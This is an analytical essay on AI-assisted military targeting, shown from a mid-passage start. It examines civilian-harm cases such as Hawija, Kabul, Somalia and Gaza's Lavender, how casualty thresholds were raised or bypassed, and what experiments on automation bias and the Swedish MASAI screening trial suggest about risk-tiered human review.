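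The bombs set off the explosives inside, and the second blast wrecked much of the district. Officials estimated that around 70 people had died. Researchers from Utrecht University, the Dutch organisation PAX and an Iraqi partner later counted at least 85 civilians killed. Many victims were displaced people sheltering nearby. In January 2025, a Dutch commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, criticised the Dutch military for relying too heavily on American intelligence and for knowing too little about the civilians in the area.

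The American method explicitly leaves secondary explosions out of its estimates, though they can be very large. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast does a given kind of damage grows with the cube root of the quantity of explosive. If a bomb containing 100 kilograms of explosive damages houses up to 50 metres away, a store of 12,500 kilograms, 125 times as much, would do similar damage up to 250 metres away. A family living 240 metres from that store would be outside the invented rule's 200-metre radius but close enough for their house to be damaged.

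In the invented list, a bunker in an ammunition depot stayed in the batch. After Hawija, a cautious commander would send every such target to a reviewer, whatever its scores. He would probably also send the launcher in the riverbed and the storehouse at the barracks, since either might contain explosives or fuel, and only two radars would remain in the batch.

Individual review did not prevent the deaths at Hawija. A Dutch officer in the coalition's command centre had the power to refuse a mission, but the strike went ahead. He could have asked how much explosive was in the building and who lived around it, but the collateral damage estimate gave him little reason to.

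### Kabul: the right car and the wrong conclusion

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Analysts had watched the car for about eight hours and thought it was carrying a bomb for another attack. Commanders approved the strike because they believed it would spare civilians.

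The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that the drone's video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought viewers could easily have missed it at the time.

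Any sensible routing rule would have sent the Kabul strike to individual review, because it took place in a crowded neighbourhood. Correct labels for the car and for a man carrying containers would not have prevented the mistake, because people drew the wrong conclusion from them. If a routing rule admits vehicles to the batch based on their labels, the same kind of error can occur there, and in open country there may be no recorded civilians nearby to trigger a review.

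### How many civilian deaths come from misidentification

Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of error is, and the Joint Chiefs gave no figures to support their remark that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA who studied military records of civilian casualties, has attributed to misidentification roughly half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan.

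Azmat Khan's 2021 New York Times investigation of the air war against Islamic State found that misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents at the places she visited, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In its own files, the military had found misidentification in only about 4 percent of cases. On Khan's figures, incidents involving misidentification harmed more than twice as many civilians on average as the others did.

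That difference makes sense, because planners who mistake a home for a military building aim at the people inside without counting them.

The estimates vary widely because they come from different wars and because researchers define misidentification differently. If a strike hits a correctly identified fighter who turns out to have children with him, one study might count it as misidentification and another as a failure to detect civilians. The gap between 4 and 17 percent also depends partly on who investigated. Khan talked to survivors on the ground, whereas military assessors often had only their own records and video, and the same video that misled an analyst before the strike may well mislead the assessor too.

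Even by the lower estimates, a rule that focuses on distance is inadequate. If between a third and a half of the harm comes from targets that were never military, the batch tier needs a separate check on what each target is and how people use it now.

### Somalia after Maven arrived

Supporters of machine identification hope it will reduce such mistakes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for evidence of this in Somalia and found none. Project Maven's software reached an airbase used by American special forces there in December 2017, and civilian harm rose afterward. The analysis appeared in November 2026, and The Intercept also published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

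This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which freed commanders from some of the Obama administration's limits on strikes outside recognised war zones. That autumn his administration replaced those limits altogether. The number of strikes also rose, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, by US Africa Command's count. Even if the risk to civilians from each strike had stayed the same, the expected harm would have risen by 80 percent between 2017 and 2019.

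To separate Maven's effect from the others, researchers would need a list of the strikes that used it, so they could compare them with similar strikes that did not. Shabibi notes that this information remains classified, so the analysis can't show that Maven caused the increase. There is also no public evidence that the software made targeting safer in Somalia.

Shabibi also describes a single strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. His friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

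If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but better detection exposed the passengers to an attack because people then misidentified them. A hybrid scheme could multiply this effect. Software that finds twice as many vehicles gives staff twice as many chances to make the same mistake, unless the commander also improves how they identify the people inside.

### Errors that a better threshold would catch

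Raising or adding a threshold helps only if the data contain some sign of the problem. Here is how that applies to the cases above and to the launcher in the invented list:

| Error | Would a stricter threshold catch it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| An unclear image of a "launcher" under a bridge | Yes, if the score is low | A second sensor |
| An expired entry, as at Minab | Yes, if the rule includes its date and nobody waives it | Recent imagery |
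| A warning in an unconnected system, as at Minab | No | Linking the databases |
| Explosives in the target, as at Hawija | No, if the estimate excludes them | Escalation by type of target |
| A correct label and a false conclusion, as at Kabul | No | Evidence about the people and their behaviour |

Minab appears twice because either remedy might have been enough. A strict limit on the age of entries would have flagged the school even if no one knew about the 2019 note, and so would a link between the databases, even if the entry had looked current. The age limit is the more general protection because it also covers buildings that no analyst noticed.

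However, most old entries are probably still correct, particularly those for bunkers and runways, so reviewers would spend much of their time confirming them. A commander could reduce this work by setting a short limit for ordinary buildings, which change use easily, and a longer one for structures that civilians could hardly use. Most of the checking would then be of ordinary buildings, where Minab suggests it is needed.

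Some errors would get past all of these measures. For example, a family might move into a disused guardhouse after the latest image was taken and before the strike. The only protection then is to have someone watch the target shortly before the attack, which a cruise missile does not provide.

### Why these cases give no error rate

The strikes on Minab, Hawija and Kabul are famous because they went badly. Nobody investigates a strike that destroys the right radar on an empty hill, so judging the low-risk label by the famous cases may make it look less reliable than it is. Those cases also leave out mistakes with few or no victims. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that the army no longer rents, the target was wrong, but the public will probably never hear of it.

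Official counts don't settle the question either. Cooper told Congress that his staff had looked into 39 incidents from a New York Times article and found that only Minab correlated with an American strike. But the UN mission has attributed a second attack that day to the United States, on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, where at least 22 people died. Yeung (2026) reports in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* that the mission thought both attacks might be war crimes.

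If the one acknowledged mistake among 13,000 targets were the only one, the error rate would be less than 0.01 percent. At the 2 percent error rate of the invented batch in the earlier examples, 260 of the targets would be wrong. The lower rate can be right only if almost every mistake has come to light, and the public evidence can't rule out the higher one, because many of the wrong targets could have been empty buildings or places that no journalist has reached. A random audit of the 13,000, including strikes that nobody has complained about, would narrow the range.

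## How thresholds have been raised, waived and avoided

A routing rule protects civilians only while commanders follow it. In Iran, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data because they were in a hurry. Wars since 2001 provide a longer record of how limits on civilian deaths are treated in practice, though much of it comes from leaks and officers' memories.

### Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, reportedly had to approve any target with an estimate of more than 30 civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*. Marc Garlasco, the former targeting analyst, put the threshold at 30. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, he says that a strike on Saddam Hussein could kill up to 29 people without anyone consulting Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush.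 In 2009 Senator John Kerry asked the Pentagon whether the policy still applied in Afghanistan. His question, reprinted in Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), gave the limit as 50, perhaps because he confused it with the number of strikes that Rumsfeld had approved. The Pentagon classified its answer.

Accounts differ on how many requests went to Washington. Michael Moseley, the general who ran the air war, said that commanders asked for clearance at least 50 times and were never refused, according to Business Insider, which drew on a book by Andrew Cockburn. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that staff briefed a list of 24 to 28 targets with high estimates up to Bush, and that American forces hit 20 of them. He didn't explain what happened to the other four to eight. The counts may differ because the list covered only some of the strikes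 that needed clearance.

The limit may have changed strikes before planners requested approval, so the lack of refusals doesn't necessarily mean that requests were rubber-stamped. The same official said that planners started with over 11,000 aimpoints, discarded many and changed others to reduce the expected harm. A planner who knows that an estimate of 35 has to go to Rumsfeld might choose a smaller bomb to bring the estimate down to 20. That strike would never appear among the requests, so a count of refusals can't measure the limit's full effect.

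The limit was weakest for strikes on Iraqi leaders, which commanders arranged at short notice. It could work only if casualties were properly estimated, and a Pentagon source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command did not make adequate damage estimates for all of these strikes because it felt it lacked the time. The United States carried out 50 of them and killed none of the intended targets. The four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. Planners relied heavily on the positions of satellite phones, which were accurate only to within 100 metres, an area of more than four football pitches in a crowded city.

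### The war against Islamic State

For much of the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, the casualty cutoff value for most targets was zero. Peter Gersten, then a deputy commander of the campaign, told Defense Daily that the number depended on the target. It would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

When Gersten expected a strike to need a value of 14 or 15, he had to ask permission. He first asked his immediate superior, who eventually told him to stop calling and ring Central Command. Gersten said he woke its head, Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

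This is one officer's memory, and the number is a figure of speech. If it is roughly right, the cutoff required a phone call but did not lead anyone else to judge the target independently. Austin may have trusted the officer because he asked only when the case was strong. The call probably still discouraged some weaker requests, since few officers want to wake a four-star general about a doubtful target.

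The United States relaxed its rules of engagement at the end of 2016. In March 2017 the campaign's commander, Stephen Townsend, acknowledged "some relatively minor adjustments" but said they were not really related to reports of rising civilian harm, according to The Cipher Brief. Ten days before he spoke, American forces bombed a building in west Mosul, killing more than 100 civilians.

The looser rules may not be to blame for those deaths, because even a cutoff of zero would probably have allowed the strike. The general who approved it did not know that the civilians were there, according to military documents that Defense Daily cites, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

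Commanders also applied the rules differently. A former officer who led a special operations task force during the Mosul campaign writes in War on the Rocks that he approved hundreds of strikes and delayed any where he saw signs of civilians. He is describing his own conduct, but his account illustrates that a looser rule permits riskier strikes without requiring anyone to order them.

### Self-defence strikes in Syria

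American strikes in self-defence are an exception to the usual targeting process because soldiers under fire can't wait for a committee's approval.

In 2021 The New York Times reported that a secret American strike cell in Syria had classed most of its strikes as self-defence, which exempted them from the usual review. The report relied largely on unnamed current and former military personnel. If they were right, the people who wanted a strike could also exempt it from the usual review by deciding that somebody was in danger.

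Suppose a cell proposes 100 strikes in a week and 30 of them are urgent. If it calls 80 of the 100 self-defence, 50 strikes avoid a review they should have had. The official limit on civilian deaths hasn't changed, and the 20 strikes that are reviewed may all comply with it. A senior officer who reads only the reviewed files would think the system was working well.

The way the military classifies the dead can further hide the problem. An American strike at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, killed dozens of people on 18 March 2019. According to Ramming Chappell (2024), the Department of Defense counted all the adult men among them as combatants, armed or not, and did not explain how it had determined their status. The Pentagon later faulted the military's first review of the strike but found no wrongdoing. Counting unarmed men as fighters lowers the recorded civilian toll, which a commander would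 use to judge whether self-defence strikes need more review.

### Gaza: limits that depended on rank

The most detailed reports of a tiered scheme concern Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the officers were unnamed and that it could not verify their claims. Two larger investigations followed in December 2024. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to Gulf Daily News, and The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

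Accounts of the Israeli military's limits on civilian harm in Gaza broadly agree. Two of +972's sources said that officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior Hamas fighter, where earlier practice had allowed none. The New York Times found that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) says previous limits had ranged from zero to five. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, put the number at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member.

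The limits were far higher for senior commanders. +972's sources said that the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one battalion or brigade commander, and about 300 in the attack on Ayman Nofal, who led a Hamas brigade. By comparison, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level target.

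The limit for junior fighters also changed during the war. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said it fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult because officers couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was at home. "Then they raised the number again," he said. His account suggests that somebody raised the limit because it was restricting attacks.

### Lavender

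Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets about two weeks into the war and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

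This is close to batch approval with one audit at the start. A sample of 300 with 90 percent correct would put the true accuracy rate between about 87 and 93 percent, so the test was informative about the lists at that time. At 90 percent accuracy, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be marked wrongly. Officers knew this, and one source said that mistakes were "treated statistically".

The test was valid only for the threshold the army used when it drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold," because superiors kept demanding more. Suppose a threshold score of 80 marks 20,000 people, of whom 90 percent are militants. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 10,000 people, of whom only 60 percent are militants. The number of wrong targets rises from 2,000 to 6,000, and accuracy over the whole list falls to 80 percent. Anyone who still quoted the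 original 90 percent would underestimate the number of errors by half.

At least one such change came from lower in the ranks. Another source said that when the number of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to a program that tracked when targets were at home. He later thought this had been a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

B. also said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that it was a man. This check would have caught cases where Lavender marked a woman, but it couldn't catch what he described as the most common error, when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

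One officer defended this practice by arguing that it was worth an analyst's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. Supporters of the hybrid scheme make much the same case, but the sorting in Gaza worked differently. The reported Israeli scheme gave targets lighter review because they had little military importance, not because striking them posed little risk to civilians. Many were at home with their families and, according to three sources, the army used only unguided bombs against them. The invented routing rule would have escalated nearly all of those strikes because of the civilians nearby. Gaza is therefore strong evidence that people can define "routine" by convenience, but we can infer little from it about the hybrid scheme as its supporters describe it.

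### Counting the people in a building

A casualty limit depends on an estimate, and some estimates in Gaza were crude. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district from the number of phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

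Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and phone data indicate that 2,000 remain. Estimated occupancy is 20 percent, so the light is green. But if only half of those present have a working phone, because the rest are children or have flat batteries, the true figure is 40 percent. Even a correct average is a poor guide to how many people are in one building, since a family that stayed may have taken in relatives. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that the military also used phone data for an evacuation map that divided Gaza into 620 sections. With 2.3 million residents, the sections averaged about 3,700 people each.

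### What Israel denies

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the full text of the Israeli military's most detailed reply. In it, the military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denies that it is a list of people whom officers may attack. The military also says that analysts must examine every target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm of each strike. According to UPI (2024), a military spokesman added that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander.

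| Reported practice | Evidence for it | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter | Unnamed officers in several investigations | Admits that the rules changed, but denies judging proportionality by category |
| Software that scores people as likely militants | Unnamed officers, and a 2023 lecture by an Israeli officer | Denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist |
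| Checks of about 20 seconds | Unnamed officers | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Software that helped to select 12,000 targets | A military press release of November 2023 | Confirmed, for a different program called the Gospel |

The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* reports the admission about the rules. The army said it had kept to the law throughout and pointed out that Hamas operates among civilians. +972's sources partly agreed about Hamas, describing tunnels under hospitals and schools. But they said the army often chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where there was no military activity.

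The military's denial about prediction is the hardest to accept, because one of its tools sounds very much like a system that predicts who is a militant. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, though people made the final decisions.

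The other denials are easier to reconcile with the leaks, because the military mostly described its directives while the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the military had publicly boasted of producing targets on a large scale.

### How long the checks took

Scholars disagree about the 20-second figure. Shoker and Dorsey still cited it in August 2026. In *What is Human in Judgment*, a study of how West Point cadets respond to AI advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

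Their doubt appears in a footnote that cites only the Washington Post investigation, which reports longer checks of between three minutes and five hours. The investigation also reports that the army cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One source said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, and another said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without confirming anything. The investigation therefore contradicts the idea that every check took seconds, but it supports the claim that some checks were close to worthless.

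+972's sources most likely differ because practice varied by unit and by week. They also disagree on timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said that the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many of those strikes followed a 20-second check.

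If Kahn and colleagues are right that the accepted confidence level mattered most, there is a stronger case for reviewing the threshold as a targeting decision. Whoever accepted a 10 percent error rate decided roughly how many people the army would wrongly mark, regardless of how long analysts spent on each file.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of the higher limits on deaths. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, as one would expect if officers used the new limits. But the army was also dropping far more bombs and giving fewer warnings. The Forward describes an Islamic Jihad commander who escaped an attack in 2014 after a warning meant for civilians. A later strike came without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family.

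### Three ways around a limit

In these wars, commanders loosened their numerical limits by raising them, granting exceptions, or describing a strike so that a lighter procedure applied.

Raising the limit on civilian deaths isn't always wrong. A limit that suits a strike on a low-level commander may be too strict for one on the head of an armed group. A government may also conclude after an attack like that of 7 October that it has more to gain from destroying the enemy's forces. But neither reason explains why the limit for a junior fighter would be 15 civilian deaths one week, five the next and more again later, or why a person's score should count as sufficient when the target list is short. In both cases the demand for targets seems to have driven the change.

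Raising a threshold at least leaves an order that an inspector can find, and granting exceptions to it leaves a list of requests. If a commander has approved all 200 requests in a year, either his officers ask only in strong cases or he isn't reviewing the requests properly. An inspector could find out which by giving a sample of the requests to another senior officer who doesn't know the original decisions. If the second officer refuses 40 percent of them, the commander has probably been approving requests without proper review.

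Relabelling a strike as "self-defence" leaves the least evidence, because its paperwork is correct for a self-defence strike. To detect it, inspectors would have to compare the label with the video and the positions of friendly troops.

They could also look for estimates that cluster just below a limit. If a command with a limit of 30 has 60 estimates of 28 or 29 and only five of 30 or 31, planners have been adjusting either the strikes or the estimates. This may be good if they chose smaller bombs or struck at night, but it is bad if they kept the same bomb and hour and only entered a lower population density. No military has published the estimates outsiders would need to check for this.

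### Limits that held

Some commanders have tightened limits and kept them that way for years. In 2003 Stanley McChrystal, then a general on the Joint Staff, explained to the press how urgent targets in Iraq got a faster review. In 2009 he took command in Afghanistan, where air strikes on villages had caused widespread anger. That July he ordered his forces to restrict air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be.

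The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 552 civilian deaths to air strikes by international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. These deaths fell 69 percent in two years, while the number of foreign troops rose steeply. The mission's count of all civilian deaths caused by these forces also fell, from 828 to 440, so soldiers did not simply replace air strikes with ground raids that killed just as many people.

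The order was probably one important cause of the fall, but the figures can't show how much of it the order explains, because the fighting moved to different districts and McChrystal changed other tactics too. Some American soldiers complained that the restrictions denied them air support when they needed it, and a count of civilian deaths doesn't include harm to soldiers. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan, and both the number of bombs dropped and civilian deaths from air strikes then rose.

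The best measurement of a stricter limit comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan. Under President Barack Obama, officials adopted a standard of "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians. *Double Standards* (2021) finds a sudden drop in civilian casualties about two years before Obama announced the policy, which matches when senior officials said in interviews that they began to apply it. The paper estimates that the standard reduced civilian deaths by 12 a month, or two per strike, and its simulation suggests that 320 casualties were avoided in total.

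The method compares the months just before the break with the months just after, so the estimated effect of the policy would also include the effects of anything else that changed at that time, such as better surveillance or a different choice of targets. The per-strike estimate is still useful because fewer strikes alone would not reduce it.

Drone operators could often watch a house in Pakistan for days and wait until the target left. A commander who has to hit 1,000 targets on the first day of a war can't wait that long, so a similar standard would force him to give up many more strikes. He would also need people to assess the civilians around each target. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey.

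In Afghanistan and Pakistan, the person at the top wanted fewer civilian deaths and was willing to lose some targets as a result. B. said that in Gaza, superiors pressed for more targets.

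## Does individual review catch errors in the targets sent up?

Even if commanders leave a routing rule alone, the hybrid scheme depends on how many errors individual reviewers catch. The invented comparison of 1,000 nominations assumed they catch 70 percent, and sorting lost its advantage when they caught less than about 48 percent. Experiments on machine advice, searches for rare objects and breast screening give some idea of whether 70 percent is realistic, though none tested people reviewing real targets.

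### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Reviewers of machine nominations can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, for example by approving a target it labels a launcher when the image clearly shows a lorry carrying pipes. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues illustrate this with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

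Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. A reviewer who approves a mislabeled nomination commits an error of commission. The batch tier builds errors of omission into the procedure, because targets the machine does not flag get no individual review.

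### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested whether 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by their wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, the cadets did ten more in which some features were partly or fully hidden. They had seven or ten seconds for each, less than the 20 seconds reported for some checks in Gaza.

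In most rounds, the cadets gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

The comparison group came from an earlier experiment with the same task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and that those who knew more were less prone to it. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

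| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as predicted by a statistical model for rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures make automation bias look rarer than it was. Judging by the number of rounds, they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Even the model's figures include rounds in which people had already made the same mistake as the adviser. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer about one time in ten.

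The 44.4 percent figure probably overstates how often people rejected good advice, since most of the cadets it counts had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. On the same assumption about the cadets' first answers, correct advice contradicted them in about 59 rounds, and they changed their answer in 29. They therefore ignored a valid correction about half the time, which would be a serious weakness in someone reviewing targets.

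The cadets' advantage over the public may not come from military training. With two possible answers, 52 percent is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But they also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and earned a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

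The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. It made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person. Both sources were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to the descriptions, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust.

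If officers behave the same way, the reason a target was sent up will affect how they review it. A reviewer who receives a "launcher" with a score of 0.71 will probably question the label. The command post in an office block had a score of 0.95 and went to a reviewer because of the civilians nearby. That reviewer may accept the identification and think only about the civilians.

### Other experiments on lethal decisions

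*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which people decided whether to kill in a simulation and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's random advice reduced accuracy by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which is mildly encouraging.

In these experiments and at West Point, people committed to an answer before they received advice. The reviewer of an escalated nomination sees the machine's label first, so they have no independent opinion to defend. Automation bias could therefore be worse in targeting than in the experiments.

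There is little evidence from military personnel. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite research by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment within the US military, which found that some military participants trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. These findings are about attitudes, and an officer who favours close oversight in a questionnaire may still rush through a long queue of targets late at night.

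The wider research has similar limits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI, criticises the use of lay participants and online workers instead of the people who would do the job. About a third of the studies it covers simulated the AI's advice rather than using a real system.

### Searching for rare errors

People are bad at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7 percent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches of baggage scans and mammograms.

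Sorting nominations changes the error rate in each group. In the invented example, 10 percent of all nominations were wrong, compared with 42 percent of the escalated ones. Supporters of sorting could fairly claim this as an advantage for reviewers, because Wolfe's participants missed the fewest objects in similar conditions, when the objects appeared often.

The advantage depends on how well the routing rule picks out errors. Suppose a cautious commander escalates 400 nominations because their database entries are old, and only four are wrong. Errors would then make up 1 percent of the cases under review, and reviewers might miss a larger share of them. Auditors who sample the batch tier face the same difficulty, since only 2 percent of its nominations were wrong in the earlier example.

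These figures may not carry over exactly, because spotting a letter or a knife on a screen is a perceptual task, whereas a targeting reviewer also has to judge whether old intelligence is still true. But boredom could affect both. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare objects to wandering attention. If that is right, shorter shifts might do more good than reminders to be careful.

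Another remedy is to plant known errors and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this reduced misses, but mainly for the kinds of object they planted most often. Eye tracking showed that participants looked towards things that resembled the planted objects but did not inspect more items. A command that planted mislabelled lorries might therefore train its reviewers to notice lorries without making them better at recognising a converted school.

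### What a label does to attention

A reviewer may look harder at an escalated nomination because it is marked as risky, while anyone who does look at an unmarked one may be less careful because it seems already cleared.

A mark can also narrow what the reviewer checks. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* links relevant cues to people ending their search too soon. In the invented list, a radio mast went to review because it stood beside a shrine. The reviewer might measure the distance to the shrine, ask for a smaller warhead and never check whether the mast was military.

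A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 "high-risk" nominations may also pay less attention to the label on the next one. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations affect a search differently depending on whether people formed them from experience or from instructions.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best test of risk-tiered review comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, clinics enrolled nearly 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 and randomly assigned half of them to AI-supported screening. Software scored each of their scans for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

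*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for scans and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
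| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI support found cancer at a 29 percent higher rate with 44 percent fewer readings. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but this result is less certain because the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 percent more, so they could conclude that the new method was not unacceptably worse.

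The radiologists saw the score before they read the scan. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create what they call a "beneficial bias", making them less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk scans or miss cancers on high-risk ones.

The radiologists had instructions to call women back for more tests if the software scored their scans in the highest 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9 percent of these women. This is good evidence that people can use their own judgment on cases that come with a strong warning.

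*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the number of cancers at each risk level among the first 80,000 women.

| AI score | Scans | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

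The cancers that radiologists found were clearly concentrated in the groups the software rated as higher risk. The six found in the lowest-risk group are harder to interpret, because radiologists who expected to find nothing there may have missed others.

The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* provides a rough check. It applied the software version used in Sweden to older scans and found that only 45 percent of interval cancers had scored 10. Under the Swedish rule, the other 55 percent would have gone to a single reader. Not all of these should have been escalated, though, because many interval cancers are not visible at the earlier screening. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20 to 30 percent had shown highly suspicious signs.

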